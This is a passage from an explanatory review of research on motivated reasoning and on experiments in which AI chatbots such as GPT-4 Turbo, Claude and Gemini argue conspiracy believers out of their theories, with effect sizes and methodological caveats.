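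Some of these studies reproduced part of the original pattern. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 Western Europeans data about immigration and classified them by Kahan's value scales rather than by party. Participants read data more accurately when it supported their views, but the more numerate ones were not more polarised. The finding about numeracy matters because Kahan and colleagues had reported even stronger results with the value scales than with party. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues did not find even that difference in accuracy. Their 1,114 participants read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every version.

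Kahan and Peters objected that some replications had used small samples of easily recruited people who might not resemble typical Americans. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also disputed a failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman. To meet the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and tested four issues in addition to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

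Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whichever side the data favoured, so this advantage did not grow with numeracy. For gun control, the issue in the original experiment, the advantage was about 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, although the interaction with numeracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

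The congeniality effect therefore seems to be real, though not on every issue. It may also be smaller than the 25 to 45 points found in the original experiment, but those figures compare people well to the left of average with people well to the right, while the 9.3-point figure is an average over everyone. The claim that numeracy enlarges the effect has much weaker support. That claim was the most distinctive prediction of Kahan's account, and its failure removes the main reason to think that skilled reasoners are especially hard to correct.

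Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found similar evidence without using the table task. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, they report that better reasoners held fewer misperceptions about the disease, whatever their politics. They suggest that party members may have been polarised because they were getting different information.

### The same pattern without a motive

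Even the congeniality effect might not come from group loyalty. The gun-ban experiment presents the same method with opposite results, a design Tappin and colleagues call outcome switching. Swapping the column headings changes whether a participant welcomes the result, but it usually also changes whether the result surprises them. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) that studies of skilled reasoners often fail to separate group identity from prior factual beliefs in this way.

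Surprise alone could produce the original result. Suppose Clara, who is good at maths and has no stake in the gun debate, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a study of a gun ban will show crime falling. She also knows that her first glance at a table of numbers is right about 70 percent of the time. Her starting odds are 4 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

- If the glance suggests that crime fell: 4 × 70/30 ≈ 9.3, so she is about 90 percent sure that it did.
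- If the glance suggests that crime rose: 4 × 30/70 ≈ 1.7, so she is about 63 percent sure that it fell, despite what she thought she saw.

In the first case she has little reason to check. In the second she is unsure, so she works out the percentages, just as a careful shopper would recheck a bill that looks too high. Because the experimenters chose numbers that are misleading at first glance, Clara reads the table correctly when it actually shows crime falling and incorrectly when it shows crime rising. A less numerate person with the same expectation would be just as unsure in the second case but might not know how to work out the answer. Numeracy therefore helps only when the correct answer is the expected one, which is what Kahan and colleagues found.

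The experiment can't distinguish Clara from a partisan who checks only unwelcome numbers, so it doesn't prove that participants behaved like her.

The most direct way to separate the effect of politics from the effect of prior expectations is to ask people what they expect before they see the data, then compare people who have the same expectation but different politics. Stagnaro and colleagues did something close to this. When they took prior beliefs into account, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is some of the best evidence from the table task that expectations don't fully explain the effect of politics. The evidence is weaker if a short survey question measures prior beliefs imperfectly, because some of their influence will then still show up as an effect of politics.

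Yu and Opfer's experiment, with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, provides weaker evidence for the importance of expectations. Numeracy did not increase political bias. However, in an unplanned analysis, numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their prior beliefs, about skin cream as well as gun control. Group identity probably doesn't explain the skin-cream result, because few people's friends would reject them over skin cream. But some of the results are hard to explain on any account. On the skin-cream task, people were right 37 percent of the time when the data agreed with their prior attitude and 61 percent when it did not, the opposite of what a bias toward prior beliefs would normally produce.

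In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's political beliefs before and after they received new information, and compared the changes with what Bayes' rule implied. People who thought more analytically ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that analytical thinkers use their ability mainly to resist unwelcome facts.

A better test would vary people's motives while holding their expectations constant. Little and Nunnari describe one by Michael Thaler. People first estimate a statistic, giving a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true figure is higher or lower, and judge whether the message is reliable. Since they considered both directions equally likely, the direction gives them no reason to trust or distrust the message. Yet people trust the message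 more when they would like it to be true. This is good evidence that motives affect political reasoning, though real corrections rarely take this form.

Little and Nunnari used more natural information. In their first study, described earlier, people saw party endorsements either before or after reasons for and against a ballot proposition. An endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason. Showing the endorsement first did not increase its influence, although it should have if party loyalty changed how people read the reasons. People seem to have used the endorsements as information about which policies they would probably like.

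Kahan could fairly answer that this study did not test his theory. He expects identity-protective cognition only on the few questions where a person's position signals membership in a group. Little and Nunnari chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so positions on them are unlikely to signal membership. The study also measured support for policies rather than belief in facts.

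Their second study didn't mention parties but did find motivated reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Knowing which side they had to defend seems to have changed how people took in the information.

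### Predictions for a correction from a chatbot

If Kahan is right about identity, a chatbot that gives a believer a lot of detailed evidence doesn't address the main problem. When a claim has come to signal membership in a group, the believer will look for flaws in each argument, and a long conversation gives them more arguments to fault. The same chatbot should do much better on false claims that no group has adopted. Kahan said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), a university press release, that information must also be presented in a way that doesn't make accepting it feel like disloyalty to one's own side. A chatbot might do this by citing people who share the user's values, or by showing that the facts are compatible with policies the user's side supports.

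Kahan's account has less clear implications for private conversations. Nobody at the refinery can see what a worker types to a chatbot at home, so admitting a mistake to it carries little risk. If people protect their standing only when others are watching, they might change their minds in the conversation and change them back among friends. If they do this unconsciously, as Kahan believes, privacy might make no difference.

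If prior beliefs and trust explain most of the resistance, a detailed and personal correction is more likely to work. Its effect should depend on how sure the person was, how strong the evidence is and how much the person trusts it. It should do better than a static correction because it answers the believer's own reasons. Skilled reasoners should change their beliefs at least as much as others who start from the same belief. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) gives this some support from two large experiments on policy opinions. Information about a policy made people rely less on their party's position on it, but getting them to think harder did not.

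Evidence can also accumulate. Ben, the reader in the earlier example who distrusted a newspaper, went from 70 percent to about 64 percent after one fact-check. Three independent pieces of evidence that were each as weak as that would take him to about 50 percent:

7/3 × (60/80)³ ≈ 0.98

But three arguments from one chatbot are not independent. If Ben thinks the chatbot is biased, he has the same reason to discount all of them, so they will move him less than independent arguments would, unless he can check some of them himself. Distrust of thechatbot would then limit how much it can change his belief, however much evidence it gives.

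Some errors may have little to do with loyalty or trust. Yu and Opfer showed half their participants the data as shaded lines that made the proportions visible. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent, by similar amounts on the political and non-political tasks. A chatbot could help in a similar way by working out the percentages for the user.

Little and Nunnari's results suggest that the style of the conversation matters too. A chatbot that draws people into a debate may give them a side to defend, even if they had little wish to defend it before, and people argue back more when researchers tell them the chatbot is biased. Tone seems to matter for the same reason. The vitriolic GPT-3 arguments discussed earlier made attitudes more extreme, but calm ones made people less certain of their views, as the political scientist Yamil Velez, one of the researchers, reports in New Instruments' *The Fairest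 Test*.

The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly for well-informed partisans who believe a claim that has come to signal membership in their group. Kahan's account implies that a correction will change their beliefs less than those of other believers who are equally sure of the claim and trust the chatbot just as much. If only prior beliefs and trust matter, the correction should change both groups' beliefs by about the same amount. An experiment could test this by measuring belief, trust and reasoning ability before the conversation.

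## How AI dialogues with conspiracy believers work

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand began this line of research with conspiracy theories, which many psychologists considered almost impossible to correct. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful, malevolent people. The usual explanation is that people believe such theories because they satisfy a need, such as the need to feel certain or unique, or because their group believes them. If so, facts should make little difference. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024, tested a simpler explanation, that believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons for believing.

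Answering a believer's specific reasons is hard because committed believers often know more details than the sceptics who argue with them, and people who share a theory may have different reasons for it. One participant who thought the 2020 election had been stolen from Trump listed dead voters, late-night deliveries of ballots, poor signature checks, illegal drop boxes and machines that switched votes. A static fact-check about voting machines would not address most of these claims.

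### The conversation

The first study ran in January 2024 with Americans from Connect, an online panel whose members take surveys for pay. The researchers matched the sample to the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 well-known theories, such as the claim that the Moon landings were filmed in a studio. They then described in their own words a theory they found convincing and explained what evidence had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, condensed the description into one neutral sentence, which participants rated from 0 to 100. This sentence stated the focal belief, the one the conversation would address.

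The researchers analysed only the 72 percent of people who named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at or above the midpoint, and agreed that the summary was accurate. They randomly assigned about 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo received each of these people's theory, rating and reasons, and was instructed to use simple language and to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. It had no web access, so it relied on its training. The participant's reasons served as the opening message, and the three rounds of conversation that followed lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

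The other 40 percent also had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, but about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The model was instructed to debate in the cats-and-dogs conversations, so those participants also spent several minutes arguing with a chatbot. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the other control participants, which suggests that arguing with an AI does not by itself weaken belief in a conspiracy theory.

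*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined conversations from a public version of the chatbot and found that most of the chatbot's messages had more than 400 words, while most users' messages had fewer than 50. Dollman also tested the chatbot on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and found its tone a little too friendly and its answers somewhat evasive. It gave its most convincing evidence late in the conversation, when Dollman asked for the single fact most damaging to the theory.

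### How far people moved

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated one (95 percent interval 13.8 to 19.7; Cohen's d = 1.15). The second study, in February and March 2024, left out the opening list of theories in case it had made people more likely to name one. It also blocked pasting, so participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7; d = 0.79).

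A smaller replication used Lucid, a supplier whose respondents mostly take commercial surveys and tend to pay less attention. Of 901 people, 211 passed the attention checks, and 101 of those believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 11 points after the debunking dialogue, but there was no control group, so the dialogue may not have caused the whole drop. In the two main studies, belief in the control groups fell by only 1 to 3 percent, so ordinary drift probably explains little of the drop on Lucid, unless inattentive people's answers drift much more.

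Most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. In the first study, the treatment group's average belief rating fell from about 84 to about 66, which is between "uncertain" and "probably true". In that group, 27.4 percent of people ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The dialogue therefore led about one in four believers to doubt the theory and made many of the others less sure.

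The d of 1.15 makes the effect look larger than it would in a survey of the general public. The analysis left out everyone whose first rating was below 50, so the first ratings varied little, and a small spread inflates d. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points (16.8 / 1.15 ≈ 14.6). With a standard deviation of 26, as in the invented example earlier, the same 16.8-point effect would have a d of 0.65.

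*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of older methods, combined 273 effects from 56 samples. Costello and colleagues put the average effect at 0.16, on a scale almost the same as Cohen's d. But many of the older experiments gave arguments to people who had never believed the theory, so their belief couldn't fall much. The AI dialogues probably did work better than the older methods, but by less than the difference in effect sizes suggests.

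All these figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the average reduction was still about 20 percent. Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

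### The believers who should have been hardest to move

If people resist facts to protect their identity, the dialogue should have failed on political conspiracy theories and on theories central to someone's worldview. The next table shows the effects in these cases, again as the paper reported them in 2024.

| Group | Drop in belief, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory about fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
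| Theory about COVID-19 | 11.8 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
| Theory "extremely important" to the person's worldview | 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.4 |
| Top tenth in belief in conspiracy theories generally | 9.1 | 2.7 to 15.4 |

The election result comes from roughly 90 people, so its interval is wide. Still, an effect of about 10 points on such a divisive claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that its believers ignore evidence. The effect did not differ significantly between types of theory, but people who gave their theory the highest importance rating changed their belief much less than average. The interval for their change only just excludes zero.

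People who had more trust in AI or in institutions changed their minds more, as Bayes' rule would predict for anyone judging a source. But even among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated effects ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points. They may have found some arguments convincing regardless of their source, or recognised facts they could check against what they already knew.

Costello and colleagues also checked whether the dialogue had backfired in less obvious groups. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants by traits such as age, trust and type of theory, then estimates how much the dialogue changed belief for each combination of traits. The estimates ranged from −20.5 to −6.6 points, meaning that belief was estimated to fall for every combination. If the dialogue had strengthened belief among older people who distrust institutions, for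 example, the estimate for that group should have been above zero or close to it.

This is good evidence against backfire in any sizeable group that the researchers' questions could identify. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because a causal forest pools similar people, which moves unusual estimates toward the average. It also can't rule out backfire in some individuals. On the public website, Dollman found that 61 percent of users became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The site had no control group, and noise alone could produce a figure like 17 percent. With the noise and the 13-point correction from the earlier example, about 18 percent of people would still give a higher rating than before.

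### Accuracy and spillover

A chatbot could also lower belief by inventing evidence. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in example conversations on 11 common types of theory. The checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias. A sample this size can't rule out occasional errors. If 2.3 percent of the model's claims were false, a sample of 128 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing none, and roughly a quarter of conversations with a dozen claims would include a false one.

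The model received the same instruction to persuade whether or not the person's theory was true. In the second study, 1.2 percent of participants named plots that really happened, such as MK Ultra, in which the CIA secretly experimented on people. The dialogue did not significantly change their beliefs, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate (the interval ran from −39 to 52 points). A comparison by plausibility is more informative, with an effect of about 16 points for the most implausible theories and 5 points, not significantly different from zero, for a group that mixed true claims with harmless theories. This suggests that the model persuaded people partly because the facts supported its arguments. However, GPT-4 Turbo made the plausibility ratings itself, so they may partly reflect how many objections it could generate.

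The conversations also affected beliefs that participants had not discussed. In the first study, participants rated the 15 well-known theories again at the end. Excluding theories that matched a participant's focal belief, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, an effect of about 6 points.

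It is less clear whether this spillover made people more accurate. Participants had also rated three real conspiracies, including the tobacco industry's. The dialogue widened the gap between belief in the true and the false ones by only 1.5 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Belief in the false theories fell by nearly 5 points relative to the control group, which implies that belief in the true ones fell by roughly 3, though the two figures come from slightly different calculations. This suggests that some of the spillover was general doubt about conspiracies, including real ones.

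### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

The most common theories in the 2024 experiment were about John F. Kennedy's assassination and hidden evidence of aliens. Antisemitic theories are a harder test because many are centuries old and closely tied to religion, ethnicity and prejudice. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested AI dialogues about these theories (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). The team included Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so the study was not an independent replication, but it used a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

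The researchers surveyed 2,432 American adults, about a third each Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half of them, 1,224 people, rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above the midpoint. The most popular was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. Each believer explained the theory they had rated highest and rated an AI-written summary of their view. A computer then assigned them to one of three groups:

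- The debunking group discussed the theory with Claude, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scolding.
- The control group discussed the pros and cons of working from home with Claude.
- The warning group had the same chat about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

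Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95 percent interval 10.5 to 15.7, d = 0.64), and by 9.3 points more than in the warning group (6.4 to 12.1, d = 0.46). The warning alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points. A month later, about half of the change remained.

Participants' reasons varied as much as the 2024 paper had supposed. The Great Replacement theory holds that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, and 60 percent of the claims people gave in support of it came from only one participant each. A fact-check prepared in advance would not have addressed many of them.

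The dialogue worked somewhat less well on people who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly overall and on those who viewed Jews least favourably. It did not significantly change participants' average opinion of Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group (3.5 to 11.2). Rabb and colleagues conclude that false beliefs help cause the prejudice. That is plausible, but Claude may also have mentioned facts that improved people's opinion of Jews whether or not they gave up the theory.

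The warning group was included to measure demand effects. Its members could tell what the researchers disapproved of but received no evidence, and they changed their beliefs far less than the debunking group did. Rabb and colleagues argue that demand effects therefore cannot explain the result. That conclusion is a little too strong, because several minutes of detailed argument may put more pressure on a person to concede than one message does. Still, if knowing what the researchers wanted were the main cause, the warning should have had a larger effect.

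### Volunteers and the order to persuade

Everyone in these experiments agreed to take part, nearly all for money. They also had to be willing to write about their beliefs, since the 2024 studies excluded people who gave incoherent answers to an opening question. Many committed believers would never sign up for such a survey or argue with a chatbot.

People were randomly assigned after they had volunteered, so self-selection doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups. Few people dropped out of the 2024 studies (1.8 and 3.7 percent), at similar rates in both groups. In the antisemitism study, 64 people left after the treatment phase began. When Rabb and colleagues assumed that none of them had changed their minds, the results stayed much the same.

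The use of volunteers limits how far the result applies. If a dialogue lowers belief by 13 points but only one believer in ten would ever have one, average belief among all believers falls by 1.3 points, assuming the others don't change. Costello and colleagues accept that few entrenched believers may choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge. They suggest building such dialogues into search engines and social media, or asking people whom believers trust to recommend them.

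The public website shows how large this selection problem could be. It had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but the great majority left without finishing a conversation, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. The people who remained were unusually well educated. Of those who stated a party, 68 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 11.5 percent on the Republican side.

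The tendency of high ratings to fall when people rate again cannot explain the drop of 12 to 17 points. The researchers studied only people who had rated their theory at or above the midpoint, but the control group had passed the same screening and its ratings hardly changed. The effect was still 12 points when measured on ratings that participants gave before writing a defence of their theory, which might have inflated their later ratings. This check was possible for 303 participants, whose theory closely matched one of the 15 they had rated before writing anything.

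However, the screening admitted people with fairly weak commitments. In the second study, the average participant rated the importance of their theory between 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 8. Someone who names the Kennedy assassination when a survey asks for a conspiracy theory may find it convincing without caring much about it.

The effect might also depend on the model having been instructed to persuade. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and may reply much more mildly to a user who mentions a conspiracy theory in passing. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the facts* (2025), the effect survived most changes to the conversation, which answers part of this objection. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asks believers to reflect on what they are unsure about, and its users also became less convinced of their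 theories. So a chatbot may not need to argue hard, but in both cases the researchers had designed the conversation to weaken the belief.

### Beliefs with a social function

Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, doubts that information can change some beliefs much, however well a chatbot presents it. He told the magazine Nautilus that a belief can be "functional", meaning it ties a person to a family, religion, community or political group. Giving up the belief would threaten those ties whatever the facts about the theory, so Oktar would not expect information alone to have "a large and robust effect". His argument resembles Kahan's about the refinery worker. Oktar adds that some people think certain questions are unknowable, which lets them dismiss any evidence. Someone who thinks the climate is too complex to study, for example, can ignore every climate scientist.

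Costello replied that the dialogues worked on average even for people who knew their theory very well, and that believers can change their minds when the evidence is good enough. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), he said the team had a "more mundane" explanation than psychological needs, which was that much of the time people "just didn't have the right information".

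The results support Costello's view for the typical participant, whose theory was not very important to them. Oktar's view is more plausible for participants who called their theory extremely important, because the effect on them was about 6 points, well below the average. The weaker effect on the most antisemitic participants also fits Oktar's view. But both patterns have other possible explanations. People to whom a theory matters may know more arguments for it or may have already heard the counterarguments.

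Importance is also an imperfect measure of what Oktar has in mind. A retired engineer might have spent years on the Kennedy assassination but have no friends who care about it, while someone with little interest in vaccines might risk a marriage by defending them. Neither experiment asked participants what they would lose socially by changing their minds, and both let them answer in private. A direct test would recruit people who attend conspiracy groups or events together, and Costello and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the dialogues would work on them.

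## What happens when the false belief belongs to a party

Someone who says that fraud decided the 2020 election also shows which side they are on, which is less true of someone who repeats a theory about the Kennedy assassination. The 2024 conspiracy experiments included only about 90 people who named 2020 election fraud. In larger experiments since then on beliefs that divide the parties, AI corrections still moved people toward the facts, usually by between 3 and 8 points out of 100, compared with 12 to 17 in the 2024 experiments.

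### Republicans who believe the 2020 election was stolen

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. The researchers recruited them before the 2024 election through Lucid, the survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention. The participants' average age was 56, and 87 percent had voted for Trump in 2020.

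Participants gave two ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One was how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of the election. The other was how sure they were of their own fraud claim, which an AI had summarised in a sentence. A computer then assigned each person to one of these groups:

- In the fact-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo answered the person's own reasons for believing in fraud.
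- In the values-tailored dialogue, the model also received a summary of the person's values and fitted its arguments to them, without revealing that it knew them.
- In the bare-statement group, GPT-4o said that the claim was false but had instructions not to use counterevidence or reasoning.
- In the control group, the model debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Only the first experiment included the values-tailored dialogue, and only the second included the pet debate. The next table shows how many points lower belief was in the first group named than in the second group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

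| Comparison | Fraud changed the result | Own fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-tailored and bare statement, first experiment | 3.7* | 4.1* |
| Values-tailored and bare statement, first experiment | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Fact-tailored and pet debate, second experiment | 3.6* | 4.4* |
| Fact-tailored and bare statement, second experiment | 1.3 | 4.6* |
| Bare statement and pet debate, second experiment | 2.3 | −0.2 |

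The full effect of the fact-tailored dialogue, measured against the pet debate, was small. After the dialogue, participants still put the chance that fraud had changed the result at roughly 76 on average, compared with roughly 80 after the pet debate. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 3 points either way.

The bare statement did not reduce people's confidence in their own claim at all, so they seem to have needed reasons before they would doubt it. On the broader question, the fact-tailored dialogue in the second experiment did only 1.3 points better than the bare statement, which could easily be chance. The difference may be small because people can give up a claim without giving up the conclusion it supported. Someone might accept that dead people did not cast thousands of votes and still think that illegal drop boxes decided the election.

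The values-tailored dialogue resembles Kahan's proposal to present facts without threatening a person's loyalties. It did no better than the fact-tailored dialogue. Its estimated effect was 1.3 points worse, and the margin of error allows for an advantage of at most about 1 point. According to the paper's abstract, both dialogues reduced participants' confidence in their claims compared with the control dialogue (the pet debate) and the bare statement. The detailed results support this only for the fact-tailored version, because Hopkins and colleagues never compared the values-tailored version with the control dialogue, and its advantage over the bare statement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

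Neither dialogue made participants significantly more likely to expect a fair count in 2024, or significantly less hostile to the other party.

In the first experiment, 15 percent of people quit the fact-tailored chat, and 7 percent quit the chat with the bare-statement model. To check whether this distorted the results, Hopkins and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who quit had changed their mind. The effect on the broader question stayed at 3.7 points in the first experiment and fell from 3.6 to 2.9 points in the second.

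A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, reports that most participants' views stayed about the same. That doesn't conflict with these results, because the thesis had only 25 participants. With the noise assumed in the earlier examples, the average change in a group that small has a margin of error of more than 5 points.

### Whether the strongest deniers moved most

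*Dialogues on Democracy* also reports in its abstract that participants with the strongest initial belief in fraud showed the largest decreases. This is weaker evidence against identity-protective cognition than it seems, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people answer again. Those participants would have shown the largest decreases even if the dialogue had worked equally well on everyone.

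In the second experiment's control group, which talked only about pets, this drift left people who had started 10 points apart only about 8 points apart. Suppose the average rating in such a group stays at 80 and the dialogue lowers everyone's belief by exactly 4 points.

| First rating | Second rating, pet debate | Second rating, dialogue | Change after dialogue | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
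| 100 | 96 | 92 | −8 | −4 |
| 60 | 64 | 60 | 0 | −4 |

The strong denier in the dialogue group drops 8 points and the weaker one doesn't move, although the dialogue had the same effect on both. Someone looking only at this group might conclude that the dialogue works best on extreme believers and fails on moderate ones.

Hopkins and colleagues compared the groups and found that the effect did not reliably depend on initial belief. In one model of the first experiment, the fact-tailored dialogue's advantage over the bare statement seemed to shrink by 1.4 points for every 10 points of initial belief, but the second experiment did not show this. In the first experiment, the advantage was 4.2 points among a group the researchers call die-hards and 3.3 points among everyone else, a difference too small to mean much.

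So the strongest deniers probably moved about as far as the others. This still counts against the view that committed partisans ignore evidence, but the result is weaker than the abstract suggests.

### Theories that are only days old

Most conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments were old enough for a language model to have learned the case against them in training. Partisan rumours often spread before anyone has made the case against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested dialogues about two recent shootings. The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and the second six days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

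Democrats and Republicans each had reason to like some theory about the Trump shooting. In a national survey the researchers cite, 11 percent of Americans believed the attack was staged, and 12 percent believed Democratic operatives had planned it. Theories about Kirk's death included a police cover-up and an Israeli plot.

The experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants who held or leaned toward a conspiracy theory about the event. Half of them discussed their theory with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to persuade them with evidence. A quarter debated cats versus dogs with it, and the rest read a static correction of 15 sourced facts about the shooting. The next table shows how much further the debunking dialogue lowered participants' belief in their theory.

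| Event | Compared with pet debate | Compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting (472 people) | 7.0 points (d = 0.38) | 5.6 points (d = 0.32) |
| Kirk killing (1,042 people) | 7.5 points (d = 0.37) | 6.5 points (d = 0.35) |

The fact list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the pet debate did (calculated by subtraction). In each experiment, the dialogues also made people about 7 points less likely to say that there was a cover-up, compared with the pet debate. They did not affect support for political violence, which was already low.

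The Kirk result is more secure than the Trump result. The researchers registered their main analyses for Kirk in advance, and the effects held under worst-case assumptions about the people who quit. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the pet debate and none in the fact list. Under the worst-case assumptions, the dialogue's advantage over the fact list could have been zero.

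Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in either experiment, but their estimates don't rule out a large one. In the Trump experiment, the effect was an estimated 1.4 points smaller for each step toward the Republican end of the party scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 2.96. Over five steps this would add up to 7 points, as much as the average effect. In the larger Kirk experiment, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval still included a difference of about 6 points over five steps.

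This comparison also doesn't test whether people resist corrections of claims that suit their own party. A Democrat who thought that Trump staged the shooting and a Republican who thought that Democrats ordered it both held such a claim. If both resisted correction equally, the corrections would have the same effect in each party. A better test would compare people whose theory suits their own party with people whose theory does not.

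### How the model argued with few facts

Both shootings happened after Gemini's training ended, so the researchers put a summary of the news into its instructions. For the Trump shooting, the summary listed confirmed facts, rumours that reporters had disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web, but it still told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of them were among the 1,042 participants, and leaving those seven out barely changed the results.

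To see how the model argued, the researchers had GPT-4o label the strategy in each sentence. Its labels matched the majority view of human coders about 92 percent of the time in a sample of 300 sentences. The model used facts and logic 9.7 percentage points less often in conversations about the Trump shooting than in those about older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown (by 7.2 points), directed people to credible sources (6.2) and asked questions that made them examine their own evidence (5.2). A typical question was "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?"

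Investigators knew more about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model argued much as it did about older theories, though it spent more time on the harm that false theories cause.

Costello and colleagues suggest that new theories may be easy to weaken because their believers, like the model, have little evidence. That would explain why the model succeeded with few facts. But the model chose its own strategies, so the experiments can't show which strategies changed people's minds. The effect was almost the same for theories about Kirk as for theories about Trump, although the model had more facts about Kirk's killer. The two experiments used different versions of Gemini, so this comparison is only suggestive.

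It is also harder to tell whether the people who changed their minds became more accurate. The Trump shooting sample included 216 people whose answers suggested a conspiracy theory without clearly stating one. Many of them may have suspected only that officials were hiding something. A few days after a shooting, that suspicion is not clearly false, and a model instructed to argue against it could talk people out of a reasonable doubt. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue did not significantly increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. In the Kirk experiment, it raised trust by about 5 points compared with the pet debate.

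### Warnings before people read the rumour

A correction can also come before the falsehood. Prebunking shows people a weak version of a false claim, along with the reasons it is wrong, to make them less likely to believe the full version later. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election.

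GPT-4o wrote warnings about rumours that votes by non-citizens had changed results in Arizona or Nevada, and rumours that voter rolls were full of dead or impossibly old people. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot and the others read an article. Within each format, a comparison group got AI-written material on voting plans and on voting rights for people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

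| | Average agreement beforehand | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 |
| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 |
| Republicans | about 7 | −0.31 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | −0.32 |

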